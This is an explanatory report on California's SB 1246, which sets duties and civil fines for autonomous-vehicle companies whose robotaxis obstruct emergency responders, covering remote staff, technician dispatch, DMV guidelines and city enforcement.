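# California's fines for robotaxis that block first responders (SB 1246)

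## Robotaxis in California and who regulates them

Senate Bill 1246 (SB 1246) is a California statute on autonomous vehicles (AVs), which can drive themselves without a person controlling or monitoring them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. A robotaxi here is an AV that carries paying passengers with no driver inside. Press reports in early October focused on one provision, a fine for companies whose robotaxis hold up emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after an official has asked for a technician.

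SB 1246 is an act of the Legislature, Chapter 1021 of the statutes of 2026, and no agency can repeal it. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, called it a "new rule", which could suggest a state agency regulation. Most California bills take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, but SB 1246 does not start to apply until 1 July 2028, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) shows. Among the early reports, IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) gave the correct year in its headline. Until that date, no court can fine anyone under the new law, even if a robotaxi traps an ambulance. However, the manufacturer (the statute's word for the company that builds or equips the AV and holds its state permit) already has duties under a 2024 law, such as answering emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds.

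### When a robotaxi cannot go on

In ordinary traffic, a robotaxi steers, brakes and finds its route without anyone at the company driving it. When the automated system meets something it cannot resolve, such as a fire hose across the lane or a police officer waving cars onto the wrong side of the road, the vehicle stops and a person has to help.

That person is normally a remote assistant, someone elsewhere who advises the vehicle but does not drive it. Under SB 1246's definition, a remote assistant can give the AV information or advice so the trip can continue, set it a new goal or task, or alert its automated system that it needs to fall back to a safe stop. For example, the assistant might confirm that a street is closed and that the car should turn round. The automated system still controls the steering and braking. A remote driver, by contrast, steers, brakes, accelerates and shifts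 gear from a distance in real time.

Signal delay is dangerous when someone is driving a car remotely, but only a nuisance when a remote assistant is helping it. In the opening findings of SB 1246, the Legislature gave this delay as its reason for wanting both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States, but the requirement it enacted covers only remote drivers.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) calls it an immobilization when a driverless vehicle stops in an active travel lane and cannot continue, so someone must retrieve it or drive it, at the scene or remotely. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives this definition. It excludes stops that a remote assistant's advice resolves, so a robotaxi that stands in an intersection for four minutes and then drives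 off with such advice was not immobilized, however long the queue behind it.

If a vehicle is stuck, the company sends a local incident technician to drive it away or tow it. Waymo's vehicles have a manual override, according to *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Transportation's June analysis of the bill. The vehicle that Zoox builds has no steering wheel, so a firefighter cannot get in and drive it.

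Waymo's remote staff routinely help its cars. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used state data to count 161,824 stops in California from July to September 2026 in which remote staff helped a car. That is about four stops per 100 rides, or one roughly every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the amount of remote help seems to grow with the miles driven, with or without a passenger. The total does not show how many stops ended within seconds and how many needed a technician.

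The number of people who do this work is less certain. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's June analysis, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a Waymo fleet of 3,000. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant, but the ratio probably overstates the load because it counts the whole fleet, in every city Waymo served, and the committee did not know how many cars were operating at once. The fleet has since grown by about a third.

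### Two state permits, and what is left to cities

A company that wants to run robotaxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers in it. The DMV's role dates to a 2012 statute that opened public roads to AV testing. The CPUC's role is older because it already licensed charter-party carriers, a legal class that includes limousine companies and in which it now places robotaxi companies. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that one commissioner put forward in September, traces the CPUC's authority to the state constitution and the Public Utilities Code.

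The DMV issues permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which is ordinary public use of the vehicle. An applicant for deployment must state the AV's operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions the company designed it to operate in. The DMV grants the permit if it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk of death or injury. A company must go back to the DMV before adding territory.

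The CPUC has matching pilot and deployment programs, each with a version for cars with a safety driver and a version for cars without one. Companies may carry passengers in both programs but may charge fares only in deployment. To charge for driverless rides, a company needs the DMV's deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan that covers matters such as hostile people around the vehicle and the needs of disabled riders. The commissioners vote on the first application. After that, staff can approve changes to the plan that fit within what the commission has already authorized, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

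Waymo's latest expansion went through the DMV and then the CPUC. The DMV approved a larger operating domain in Northern and Southern California on 21 November 2025, and Waymo sent its revised safety plan to the CPUC on 28 January 2026. In May, CPUC staff asked for more information on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during large operational disruptions. They approved the plan on 14 August. The process took almost nine months, compared with about two months for Waymo's previous expansion in 2025. The approval added Sacramento and San Diego to Waymo's existing service in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, according to *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

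Local bodies have little say over robotaxis, as the same proceeding shows. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs buses and trolleys, protested that Waymo vehicles could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks, citing what happened in San Francisco during a power outage in December 2025. It also argued that cities and counties should have a say in whether robotaxis operate there. Waymo replied that the commission had already refused to give municipalities a veto, which would have produced a patchwork of local regulations. CPUC staff sided with Waymo. Under the commission's procedure, a protest cannot rest on policy objections when the request follows existing orders. The staff wrote that the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road, and that anyone who wants local control should raise it in the CPUC's separate rulemaking on AVs. This reasoning is procedurally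 sound, but it meant that the staff did not rule on the transit system's concern about blocked tracks.

Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote SB 1246, tried to change this division of power in 2024 with SB 915. That bill would have required a robotaxi company to get local authorization before operating within a city's limits, but it never left the Assembly's transportation committee, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026).

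Cities have some tools for dealing with robotaxis. A police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice of AV noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV, although the notice carries no set penalty. Emergency officials can direct a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area. City attorneys can already go to court over violations of law by charter-party carriers, as the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance pointed out. But a city cannot decide whether robotaxis operate on its streets, or how many. SB 1246 does not change this, but it lets cities and counties bring a new claim in court. In the bill's findings, the Legislature observed that neither the DMV nor the CPUC is responsible for weighing all the public interests that robotaxis affect.

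### Companies, fleets and trips in late 2026

California permit counts are easy to misread because companies hold different permits from different agencies. In June 2026, the Assembly Committee on Transportation counted 36 companies with a DMV permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six with a permit to test without a driver. It wrote that three companies had received a driverless deployment permit, but also that "one or two" currently had a deployment permit and that General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had lost its permit. Three is therefore probably the number of companies that have ever received one.

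Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, holds the only active driverless deployment permit listed in CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*; Cruise's entry is marked as suspended. In August 2026, Waymo provided every paid driverless ride in the state, according to the newsletter Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, has the DMV's permission to test without a driver and a place in the CPUC's driverless pilot, so its rides in San Francisco are free. Popa (2026), in *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, reported that on 30 July 2026 Zoox won a federal exemption to charge for rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel, with a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year. The exemption does not replace the California permits, and Zoox sold its first rides in Las Vegas. In late November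 it began driving in Santa Monica with its own employees as passengers, according to Hall (2026) in *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*. Whether a company charges fares may matter under SB 1246, since the 30-minute fine applies only to AVs operating as commercial vehicles.

Nuro is at an earlier stage. It plans a Bay Area service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and by June 2026 it was one of five companies with both a DMV permit for driverless testing and a CPUC permit for pilot rides with a safety driver, according to Future Transport News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. It had nearly 100 test vehicles across several states.

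Tesla calls its Bay Area service "Robotaxi", but a human sits in the driver's seat and the company holds an ordinary charter-party permit. Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director of the CPUC, said in March that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). Tesla therefore does not file the quarterly reports required of Waymo and Zoox.

Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. It had more than 1,200 vehicles in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg estimates relayed on 1 September in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). San Diego opened to riders that day. In October, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a total of 4,000 vehicles. By that count, a little over half of Waymo's cars were in California.

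Waymo's territory is growing faster than its traffic. Its CPUC filing for the third quarter listed 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. Hubbard cautions that the area Waymo reports on is not the same as the area where people can get a ride, and Waymo has said that the rollout will be gradual. One step came in late October, when the company enlarged its service areas in Los Angeles, San Diego and the Bay Area as part of an expansion of nearly 250 square miles across five US markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

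In September 2026 Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day and 50 per cent more than a year earlier. July and August had been weak, which Hubbard links to a pause in freeway driving that ended only in late July. Rides for the quarter totalled 4.08 million, 3 per cent fewer than in the previous quarter. Miles driven still rose 18 per cent to 33.3 million. The cars had no rider aboard for nearly half of those miles, so a firefighter who approaches a stopped robotaxi may well find nobody inside.

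Waymo reportedly aims to have 8,000 vehicles across all its cities by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). If it keeps to that schedule, its fleet at the end of 2027, six months before SB 1246 becomes operative, will be five times its October 2026 size.

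## What the new law requires of robotaxi companies

Most of the duties in SB 1246 are in a new chapter of the Vehicle Code, sections 38800 to 38807. The Legislature also rewrote section 38751, which contains the emergency hotline rules it passed in 2024, and added a Vehicle Code section on remote drivers (38754) and a Penal Code section on police training.

Some summaries still describe requirements that lawmakers removed from the bill. GovBuddy's machine-written summary, for example, lists a minimum of one remote worker for every three vehicles and a California driver's license for all remote staff and technicians. Neither requirement is in the law Newsom signed, which GovBuddy reprints in full below the summary.

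Some of the duties apply to every AV manufacturer, and others only to an AV "that operates as a commercial vehicle". The new chapter doesn't define that phrase, but the police training section ties it to section 260 of the Vehicle Code, the state's general definition of a commercial vehicle. A court would probably apply the same definition to the rest of the act. A robotaxi with a paying passenger is the clearest case.

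### Remote staff and network capacity

When a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, the first help comes remotely, by phone or data link. The 2024 law already requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. SB 1246 also requires them to have enough network capacity and enough people to respond.

The company must have a contract with a telecommunications provider that reserves or otherwise assures enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it would need to run at once. The company calculates that number itself from its "operational design, hazard analysis, and capacity planning". The act does not assign any agency to approve the number, so a company that plans for an ordinary Saturday night can buy less capacity than one that plans for a citywide power cut. But after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, a company would struggle to defend a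 hazard analysis that left out such a power cut.

The company must also schedule enough remote drivers or remote assistants to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The only exception is for a vehicle whose cellular connection is impaired by a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's direct control, so a high volume of calls does not excuse a delay. The law sets no ratio of staff to vehicles, so a company can use few remote staff if its software rarely requires their help, but outsiders will find it hard to tell beforehand whether the staffing is adequate.

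The DMV's permit process covers these capacity and staffing duties, although the civil penalties in section 38806 do not apply to them. The department may not renew or reinstate a permit, or let a company expand its operational design domain, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully complies. Waymo would have to certify this each time it wanted new territory. However, the act does not require the DMV to verify the company's certification.

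Officials order a company's other robotaxis away from a scene by sending what the law calls an emergency geofencing message. A company must already pass the message on to its fleet within two minutes. SB 1246 also requires the company to confirm receipt to the official within the same two minutes, so a fire captain who hears nothing back will know to call the hotline. The permit certificate does not cover this duty, because the Legislature put it in a different subdivision.

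### Sending a technician

Remote help sometimes fails, and until now no statute has required the company to send anyone. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) wrote for the League of California Cities that companies do not have to provide help at the scene, so local crews may have to deal with the vehicle. The League supported the bill and had an interest in making this point, but the 2024 law supports it. That law requires companies to have someone on the phone who can immobilize the car, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs, but it does not require them to send anyone to the scene.

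Section 38801 requires a company to immediately dispatch a local incident technician whenever an emergency response official or a 911 dispatch center requests one. The company must also send one immediately, without a request, when it receives notice, "electronically or otherwise", of a crash or other incident that immobilizes the vehicle, obstructs traffic or emergency access, creates a road hazard, or requires someone on site to remove the vehicle safely and in good time.

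Companies must already monitor every driverless vehicle continuously, so they will normally know about a stuck car before anyone calls. But the law's wording may be too broad. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for three minutes until a remote assistant tells it how to get around a delivery van, under a literal reading the car has obstructed traffic and a technician should have set out at once. Waymo's remote staff help its cars so often that the Legislature is very unlikely to have wanted a technician sent out for every such stop.

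The DMV would not count that stop as an immobilization, but the new chapter does not adopt the DMV's definition, and it lists obstruction separately. A court might still limit the duty to vehicles that need someone on site. Companies will surely argue for that reading, since each violation of section 38801 carries a penalty of up to $5,000.

For commercial vehicles, section 38801 also lets officials ask for a technician over the hotline or the vehicle's voice link. An official may do this after deciding that the remote staff cannot reasonably deal with a request. The reason can be a collision, an immobilization, an obstruction, or any other safety issue that needs someone there in person. The official judges whether remote help has failed, so a company cannot withhold the technician because its remote assistant wants more time.

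Section 38801 requires the company to dispatch a technician immediately but sets no deadline for the technician's arrival. A company that immediately sends someone across Los Angeles in rush hour has complied with this section, although the separate 30-minute fine may still apply if the car is delaying an emergency crew.

Emergency response officials can make these requests, a group that includes dispatchers, peace officers, and members of police, fire and emergency medical services. For the new chapter, the Legislature added traffic control, traffic enforcement and parking enforcement staff from public agencies, so a parking officer directing cars around a stalled robotaxi can ask for a technician. The addition does not extend to section 38751, so parking officers are not named among those who can send a geofencing message. Neither list names transit supervisors, who may have to deal with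 a robotaxi on trolley tracks. Both lists are open-ended, though, so a transit agency could argue that its staff belong on them.

### Who may serve as a technician

A company can use its own employees as technicians, and the act sets no minimum number for them. If it hires a contractor, the contractor must either employ at least 50 local incident technicians or contract with a tow truck operator that already has an arrangement with the Highway Patrol, a local police agency, the state Department of Transportation or a local transportation agency. A place in a rotational tow program, in which police call local tow firms in turn, counts as such an arrangement.

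The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance called the figure of 50 "seemingly arbitrary" as a safety measure, since limiting who may do the work could make it harder to clear a car within 30 minutes. The committee reasoned that a smaller tow company might do better if the nearest technician is half an hour away. It also acknowledged that the rule could create jobs and that a regular technician would know the vehicles and the company.

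The version before that committee in July had no separate route for tow operators. The enacted version adds one, which largely resolves the committee's objection. Read literally, though, the act requires the business that contracts with the tow operator to be a contractor of the manufacturer, so Waymo would need a middleman between itself and the local tow firm. Lawmakers probably did not intend this. The act also does not specify where a contractor's 50 technicians must work, so a national firm with 50 people but only a handful in Sacramento would qualify there.

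The technician a company sends must have the authority to coordinate with emergency officials on its behalf, and both the authority and the ability to move the vehicle manually or tow it. A trained person with access to the manual controls may be enough for a Waymo car, but a Zoox vehicle has no steering wheel, so the technician will often need a tow truck.

### When many vehicles fail at once

The act has a separate rule for failures across a fleet. If such a failure may create a traffic hazard or impede emergency response, the company must immediately tell the affected cities and counties, including their emergency dispatchers, where the affected vehicles are and what state they are in. If it cannot recover the vehicles remotely, it must also deploy technicians "where appropriate." This duty is weaker than the one for a single car, but the single-car duty still applies during a fleetwide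 failure when an official requests a technician for a particular vehicle.

The Legislature narrowed the definition of these events before it passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance had warned that the June version would cover any event affecting "multiple" vehicles on the same system, wherever they were, and that dispatchers could be overwhelmed with notices about minor incidents. The enacted definition covers only events that immobilize a "substantial number" of one manufacturer's vehicles within a local jurisdiction or prevent them from driving safely or as intended, or that are likely to do either. The act gives no figure for "substantial", so twenty cars might qualify in a small city but not in San Francisco.

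The event must also arise from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared operational system. A power cut alone doesn't meet this condition, so if traffic lights go dark and a fleet stops, the duty to give notice depends on whether the stoppage arose from something the cars share, such as how their software treats a dark signal. A city would have a good argument that it did, since vehicles that run the same software tend to fail in the same way. A company could answer that the electric utility caused the stoppage.

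### Vehicles without manual controls

Firefighters can often clear a blocked street by getting into the car and moving it. If a commercial AV has no steering wheel, pedals or manual override, section 38803 requires the manufacturer to enable its remote staff to put the vehicle in neutral so that an official can move it, move it as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it stationary until the official gives other directions. If these measures do not get the vehicle out of the way, the company must immediately send a technician or a tow operator, as the official requests.

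An earlier version of the bill would have required a manual override inside every commercial AV without a driver. The Assembly Committee on Transportation proposed the remote options instead, with Zoox's design in mind. It also warned that federal law generally prevents states from setting vehicle safety standards that are inconsistent with federal ones, and that a state agency would not normally write design requirements for an override. Lawmakers reduced the risk of conflict with federal law by regulating what remote staff can do instead of requiring an override in the cabin, although section 38803 still has some influence on vehicle design.

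The law joins the three options with "or", so a company could argue that the ability to switch the vehicle off is enough. That would help a crew that wants to work safely around the car but not one that needs to get past it. Neutral is the most useful option on a narrow street, because a few people can then push the vehicle aside. All three options depend on a working data link, so in a network failure, a crew blocked by a robotaxi with no steering wheel may have to wait for the tow truck.

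The DMV may not permit deployment of any AV that does not comply with section 38803, which is a potentially severe sanction. The rule would matter most when Zoox applies for a California deployment permit.

### Where remote drivers may work

Under section 38754, a remote driver must be in the United States and hold a license that is valid for driving in California and of the right class, with any endorsements the vehicle requires. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary from San Francisco's county transportation authority, shortens the license requirement to "U.S. driver's licenses", but the statute requires a license valid for driving in California.

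A license from Nevada or Ohio can meet that requirement. Earlier versions of the bill required a California license, and required it of technicians and remote assistants too. The Assembly Committee on Transportation objected that this would have shut out workers in other states, because a person must live in California to get one. It also noted that the U.S. Supreme Court has generally been skeptical of residency requirements for jobs.

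The state's regulations already go further than the statute on remote drivers' qualifications. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver needs a DMV permit, three years with a valid license, a fairly clean driving record and no conviction for driving under the influence in the previous ten years. A remote assistant needs training and a valid driver's license. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends these rules to vehicles in ordinary commercial use. The DMV first proposed requiring a permit for remote assistants too, but dropped that from the final rule, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

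Neither set of qualifications specifies a place of work, so SB 1246's location requirement is new. It will affect few of the people who help robotaxis today, since most are remote assistants, whom companies may still employ abroad.

### The DMV's response-time guidelines

The Legislature left the DMV to decide how quickly a technician should arrive. Section 38802 requires the department to adopt guidelines with reasonable response times, counted from when an official or a 911 center requests a technician. These times do not apply to incidents that a company discovers by itself.

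The May version of the bill would have had the DMV set maximum times by regulation. The Assembly Committee on Transportation thought companies would fail to meet these limits because traffic is unpredictable. It cited the 194,547 crashes that California police reported in 2023 and the 87 hours a year that the average Los Angeles driver loses to congestion. The objection is strongest against a single statewide maximum. However, ambulance services also work in traffic, and a company can station its technicians closer to where its cars drive.

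The department must weigh several factors that point toward different times for different places:

- whether the area is urban, suburban, rural or remote;
- the type and severity of the incident, including any risk to public safety;
- road and traffic conditions, such as a freeway, a busy intersection or an evacuation route;
- the size and concentration of the company's local fleet, and whether it has enough technicians for several incidents at once;
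- other operational or safety needs, including those of first responders.

Fleet size could be the most important factor as Waymo grows. A company with 1,200 cars around San Francisco and a few technicians might meet a 20-minute standard on most days but miss it badly when 30 cars stop at once.

The guidelines are due "on or before July 1, 2028", the same day the chapter becomes operative. If the DMV waits until the deadline, companies will learn the standards on the day they take effect, with no chance to hire people or open depots beforehand. The instruction to the DMV is part of the same chapter, so the department is under little legal pressure to finish early. It could still publish a draft in 2027, and companies would have good reason to ask for one.

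By early December 2026 the press had reported no draft or timetable. The DMV has meanwhile used other powers. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reported on 17 November that the DMV had barred Waymo's cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. If the ban lasts, the DMV will have little recent experience of driverless Waymo cars on freeways, one of the settings it has to consider.

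A company that arrives later than the DMV's guidelines recommend does not automatically violate the law, because section 38806 penalizes only breaches of section 38801 and long obstructions of emergency work. City lawyers could still cite the guidelines in court as evidence of what counts as a reasonable response. Conversely, if the DMV decides that 50 minutes is reasonable on a remote mountain road, a company could arrive in 40 and still face the 30-minute fine, because that limit applies statewide.

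### Police training and public data

Officers at the scene need to know that a technician is available, so the act requires the Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training (POST), the state body that sets standards for police instruction, to create one or more courses on commercial AVs. The courses must cover the state rules that apply in an emergency, how to deal with the vehicles, how to use a manual override, and how to issue a notice of AV noncompliance. POST must consult the Highway Patrol, local police, the State Fire Marshal's office, dispatchers, traffic officials and AV experts. Companies may help teach the courses.

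Attendance at the courses is voluntary, and police agencies can choose whether to use the guidelines that POST must write for them. The Legislature set a date for the duty to begin but no deadline for creating the courses. In the first months after July 2028, some officers may therefore have the right to call for a technician without having received training that covers it.

POST will also set requirements for the override training that manufacturers give, certify their training material, and charge them for the cost. Under section 38751, this training is for law enforcement and firefighters, so a police standards body will certify what fire crews learn. Companies do not have to train paramedics who do not work for a fire department, or give them access to the override system. The act also refers to "written guidance" that manufacturers must provide, but no other provision in it requires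 such guidance. The nearest equivalent is the First Responder Interaction Plan, a set of instructions that the DMV's regulations already require.

Finally, companies must keep records of how long technicians take to respond, and of how they handle fleetwide failures, emergencies, immobilizations, obstructions, crashes and officials' requests. They must send these records every quarter to the DMV, which may share them with the CPUC. The technicians' response times are the main addition to what the DMV already collects. The Assembly Committee on Transportation complained that an earlier version of the bill duplicated much of that existing data, including reports of immobilizations.

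The first quarterly reports will cover July to September 2028, after the guidelines are due. The DMV will therefore have to decide what counts as a reasonable response before it receives the required data on response times, unless companies voluntarily share some early. Every quarter, the DMV must publish on its website summary statistics for each manufacturer. The Legislature did not specify which statistics, so the DMV could publish an average response time and leave out how many technicians took longer than 30 minutes.

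## The 30-minute penalty and who enforces it

SB 1246 sets two fines, both in section 38806 of the Vehicle Code. A court may fine a company up to $10,000 for each commercial AV that obstructs or interferes with emergency or police work for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician. It may also fine a company up to $5,000 for each violation of section 38801, which requires companies to send technicians and to warn cities about fleetwide failures. Both fines are civil penalties, so they don't require a criminal conviction.

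The amounts are maximums with no minimum, so a judge who finds that a company broke the law may still order it to pay nothing.

### What a city must prove

Under the text GovBuddy reprints, a city must show that the AV was operating as a commercial vehicle and that an emergency response official requested a local incident technician to win the larger penalty. It must also show that the AV obstructed or interfered with "emergency events, emergency operations, or law enforcement operations" for more than 30 minutes after the request.

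The first condition depends on the general definition in section 260 of the Vehicle Code, if courts apply it as expected. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a commercial vehicle as one "used or maintained" to carry people for hire, compensation or profit, or one designed, used or maintained primarily to carry property. The word "maintained" helps cities because it covers an empty robotaxi on its way to a pickup, and robotaxis in California drive nearly half their miles without a rider.

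The definition also covers delivery vehicles and driverless trucks, although Moon's headline mentions only robotaxi companies. It excludes an AV that takes its owner to work. Zoox is harder to classify while its San Francisco rides are free, because the company could argue that nobody hires its vehicles, and a city could answer that Zoox maintains them for a paid service. The $5,000 penalty mostly avoids this problem because the basic duty to send a technician applies to every AV.

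A city can seek the $10,000 penalty without proving that the company was slow or careless, even if the technician set out immediately. The company has 30 minutes to end the obstruction, which may take until well after the technician arrives. If a technician reaches a Zoox vehicle in 20 minutes and needs another 15 to get it onto a tow truck, the company has missed the limit. A remote assistant who gets a car moving after 12 minutes meets the limit without anyone going to the scene.

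The new chapter sets a penalty for obstructing emergency work with a commercial AV, but no separate section prohibits the obstruction. The March version of the bill did contain such a ban, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). A company could therefore argue that it violated no duty. That argument is weak because section 38806 itself calls the obstruction a violation, and the $10,000 penalty would otherwise serve no purpose.

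### A blocked fire engine, minute by minute

In this example, a robotaxi stops across a narrow street at 2:00 and blocks a fire engine on its way to a call. The captain talks to a remote assistant through the car's voice link until 2:10, then gives up and requests a technician. The table shows how the result changes depending on when the road clears and when she makes the request.

| Technician requested | Road clears | Length of obstruction | Minutes that count | $10,000 penalty |
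| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10 | 2:38 | 38 minutes | 28 | Not available |
| 2:10 | 2:40 | 40 minutes | 30 | Not available |
| 2:10 | 2:45 | 45 minutes | 35 | Available |
| 2:00 | 2:38 | 38 minutes | 38 | Available |

In the first row, the car holds up the engine for 38 minutes, but the ten minutes before the request do not count. In the second row, exactly 30 minutes count, which is not "more than" 30. In the last row, the car also blocks the street for 38 minutes, but all of them count because the captain asked for a technician immediately.

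Fire departments therefore have a reason to tell crews to make the request early, even while a remote assistant is still trying to help. The captain could probably ask at 2:00, because the general duty to dispatch on request doesn't require her to decide first that remote help has failed. The separate duty for commercial vehicles does require that decision.

The $5,000 penalty depends on when the company sent someone. The company's duty to send someone may begin at 2:00, before the captain asks, if it learns from the car's data that the car is obstructing emergency access. The captain's request at 2:10 is a second reason to do so immediately. If nobody sets out until 2:20, the city can seek up to $5,000 for the late dispatch, even if the road clears at 2:38 and the larger penalty does not apply.

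If the technician instead leaves at 2:01 and clears the road at 2:38, the city can probably seek neither penalty, even though the fire engine has been delayed 38 minutes. If the technician leaves at 2:01 but clears the road at 2:45, the city can seek only the $10,000 penalty.

If ten vehicles each interfered with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after a request, the maximum penalty for the obstruction is $100,000. If the company also sent a technician to each car late, ten violations of section 38801 could add $50,000, for a total of $150,000. This assumes that a court may impose both penalties for the same car. A city could try to count the missed dispatches at 2:00 and 2:10 as separate violations, which would bring the total to $200,000. Failure to warn the city about a fleetwide breakdown could add another $5,000.

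The maximum penalty is the same whether ten cars block a street for 31 minutes or five hours, although the judge must take the duration into account.

### Who brings the case

A city attorney or a county counsel, the lawyer for a county government, seeks the fine by filing a civil lawsuit. A judge decides whether the company must pay and how much, and the money goes to the city or county that sued. Police officers, the DMV and the CPUC do not impose the fine. Moon's headline describes "California" as fining the companies, which is accurate only in that a state law allows the fine.

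A city cannot collect either penalty without going to court. The SFCTA summary could also mislead on this point, because it lists the fines and then adds that cities and counties can "also take legal action", as if these were separate remedies. The summary attaches the $5,000 fine to "other violations" in general, but that fine applies only to violations of section 38801.

Senator Cortese and the bill's sponsor, the labor union SEIU California, originally wanted a quicker process. They told Senate Judiciary Committee staff that they intended local governments to enforce the penalties much like traffic violations. The staff thought a court would probably not read the bill that way, because civil penalties generally go through the courts, and suggested that Cortese clarify the process. The enacted text does so by providing for a civil action.

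The fire captain's report is therefore only the first step. The city attorney's office must then decide whether a penalty of at most $10,000 or $15,000 justifies suing a company with far more lawyers. Section 38806 has no provision for a winning city to recover its legal fees. A city could save money by combining several incidents into one case, which might also increase the award because repeated violations count against the company.

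City attorneys, district attorneys and the Attorney General can already sue over violations by charter-party carriers, so the new law gives city attorneys less new power than it gives county counsels. The Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bigger change for AVs that carry only goods, which the CPUC does not regulate, and calls local enforcement against them "maybe unprecedented". Section 38806 gives no role to the Attorney General or district attorneys, so if a city decides not to sue, no state lawyer can seek the new penalties under it.

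Where a violation occurs determines who may sue. A city can act on violations within its limits, and a county can act on those in its unincorporated areas, which lie outside any city. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance in Santa Monica, the case would go to the city attorney, while a case in unincorporated East Los Angeles would go to the county counsel. San Francisco is both a city and a county, so this distinction doesn't matter there.

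Counties can probably sue only over violations in unincorporated areas. The bill specifically gives them those areas, which would be pointless if they could already sue over violations anywhere in the county. This reading also matches how the Senate Judiciary Committee described the March version. However, the preceding sentence of the bill lets a jurisdiction sue over violations within the limits of the "city, county, or city and county". Since every city lies inside a county, a county might claim that it can sue over incidents in its cities too, and a company could then face two lawsuits over one car.

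These boundaries do not always match the way emergency services work. A county fire department may serve a city that has no department of its own. If a robotaxi blocks one of the county's engines there, the city has to bring the case and keeps the money. An independent fire district or a transit agency cannot bring a case.

The law does not reserve the penalty money for emergency services, and a patient whose ambulance came late receives none of it. The enacted law only partly protects taxpayers from the cost of moving stalled AVs, although Conklin wrote for the League of California Cities that the penalties and other provisions would do so. The company has to send and pay for the technician, but the act does not reimburse a fire department for its crew's time. If firefighters push a car aside after 20 minutes, the city cannot claim the $10,000 penalty, and it can claim the $5,000 penalty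 only if the company violated section 38801.

### How a judge sets the amount

Before imposing either penalty, the court must consider:

- the nature, severity, duration and consequences of the violation;
- any interference with emergency response, traffic or public safety;
- whether the violation was isolated or repeated;
- any other relevant mitigating or aggravating circumstances.

These factors affect both whether the company should pay and how much. The maximum penalty is the same for a car that delays an engine for 35 minutes while another crew puts out a small kitchen fire and for one that keeps paramedics from a patient in cardiac arrest. A judge would presumably treat the two cases very differently.

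Repetition will be hard to assess for large fleets. A company with more than a thousand cars in San Francisco and one obstruction a month has clearly repeated the violation, but it might also have a low rate per mile. The act includes no instruction for judges to adjust for fleet size. City lawyers will want to use the number of incidents, while companies will want to use the rate per mile, and both can present their figures as relevant circumstances.

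The court "may" also consider circumstances beyond the company's reasonable control that materially contributed to the violation. Plausible examples are a flooded road that delays the technician or a mobile network failure that prevents remote staff from reaching the car. Because this is discretionary, a judge can accept that the network failed and still impose the full penalty. By contrast, the staffing rule in section 38751 has an outright exception for wider telecommunications failures.

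A company could argue that the judge has less choice than the word "may" suggests, because the court has to consider "mitigating circumstances", and these surely include causes outside the company's control. In practice, most judges would hear the evidence either way. The harder dispute will be over what the company could have controlled. For example, it cannot prevent a power cut, but it decides how many technicians are on duty.

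A company might also argue that the firefighters could have used the manual override to move the car themselves. The law gives them access to the override if the vehicle has one, but does not require them to use it. A judge might give this argument some weight if a trained crew stood beside a car with a steering wheel for half an hour, but very little if the crew was busy with a fire.

### Duties that carry no fine

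Section 38806 does not penalize most of the duties in the act. The DMV's control over permits backs many of them instead.

| Duty | What backs it |
| --- | --- |
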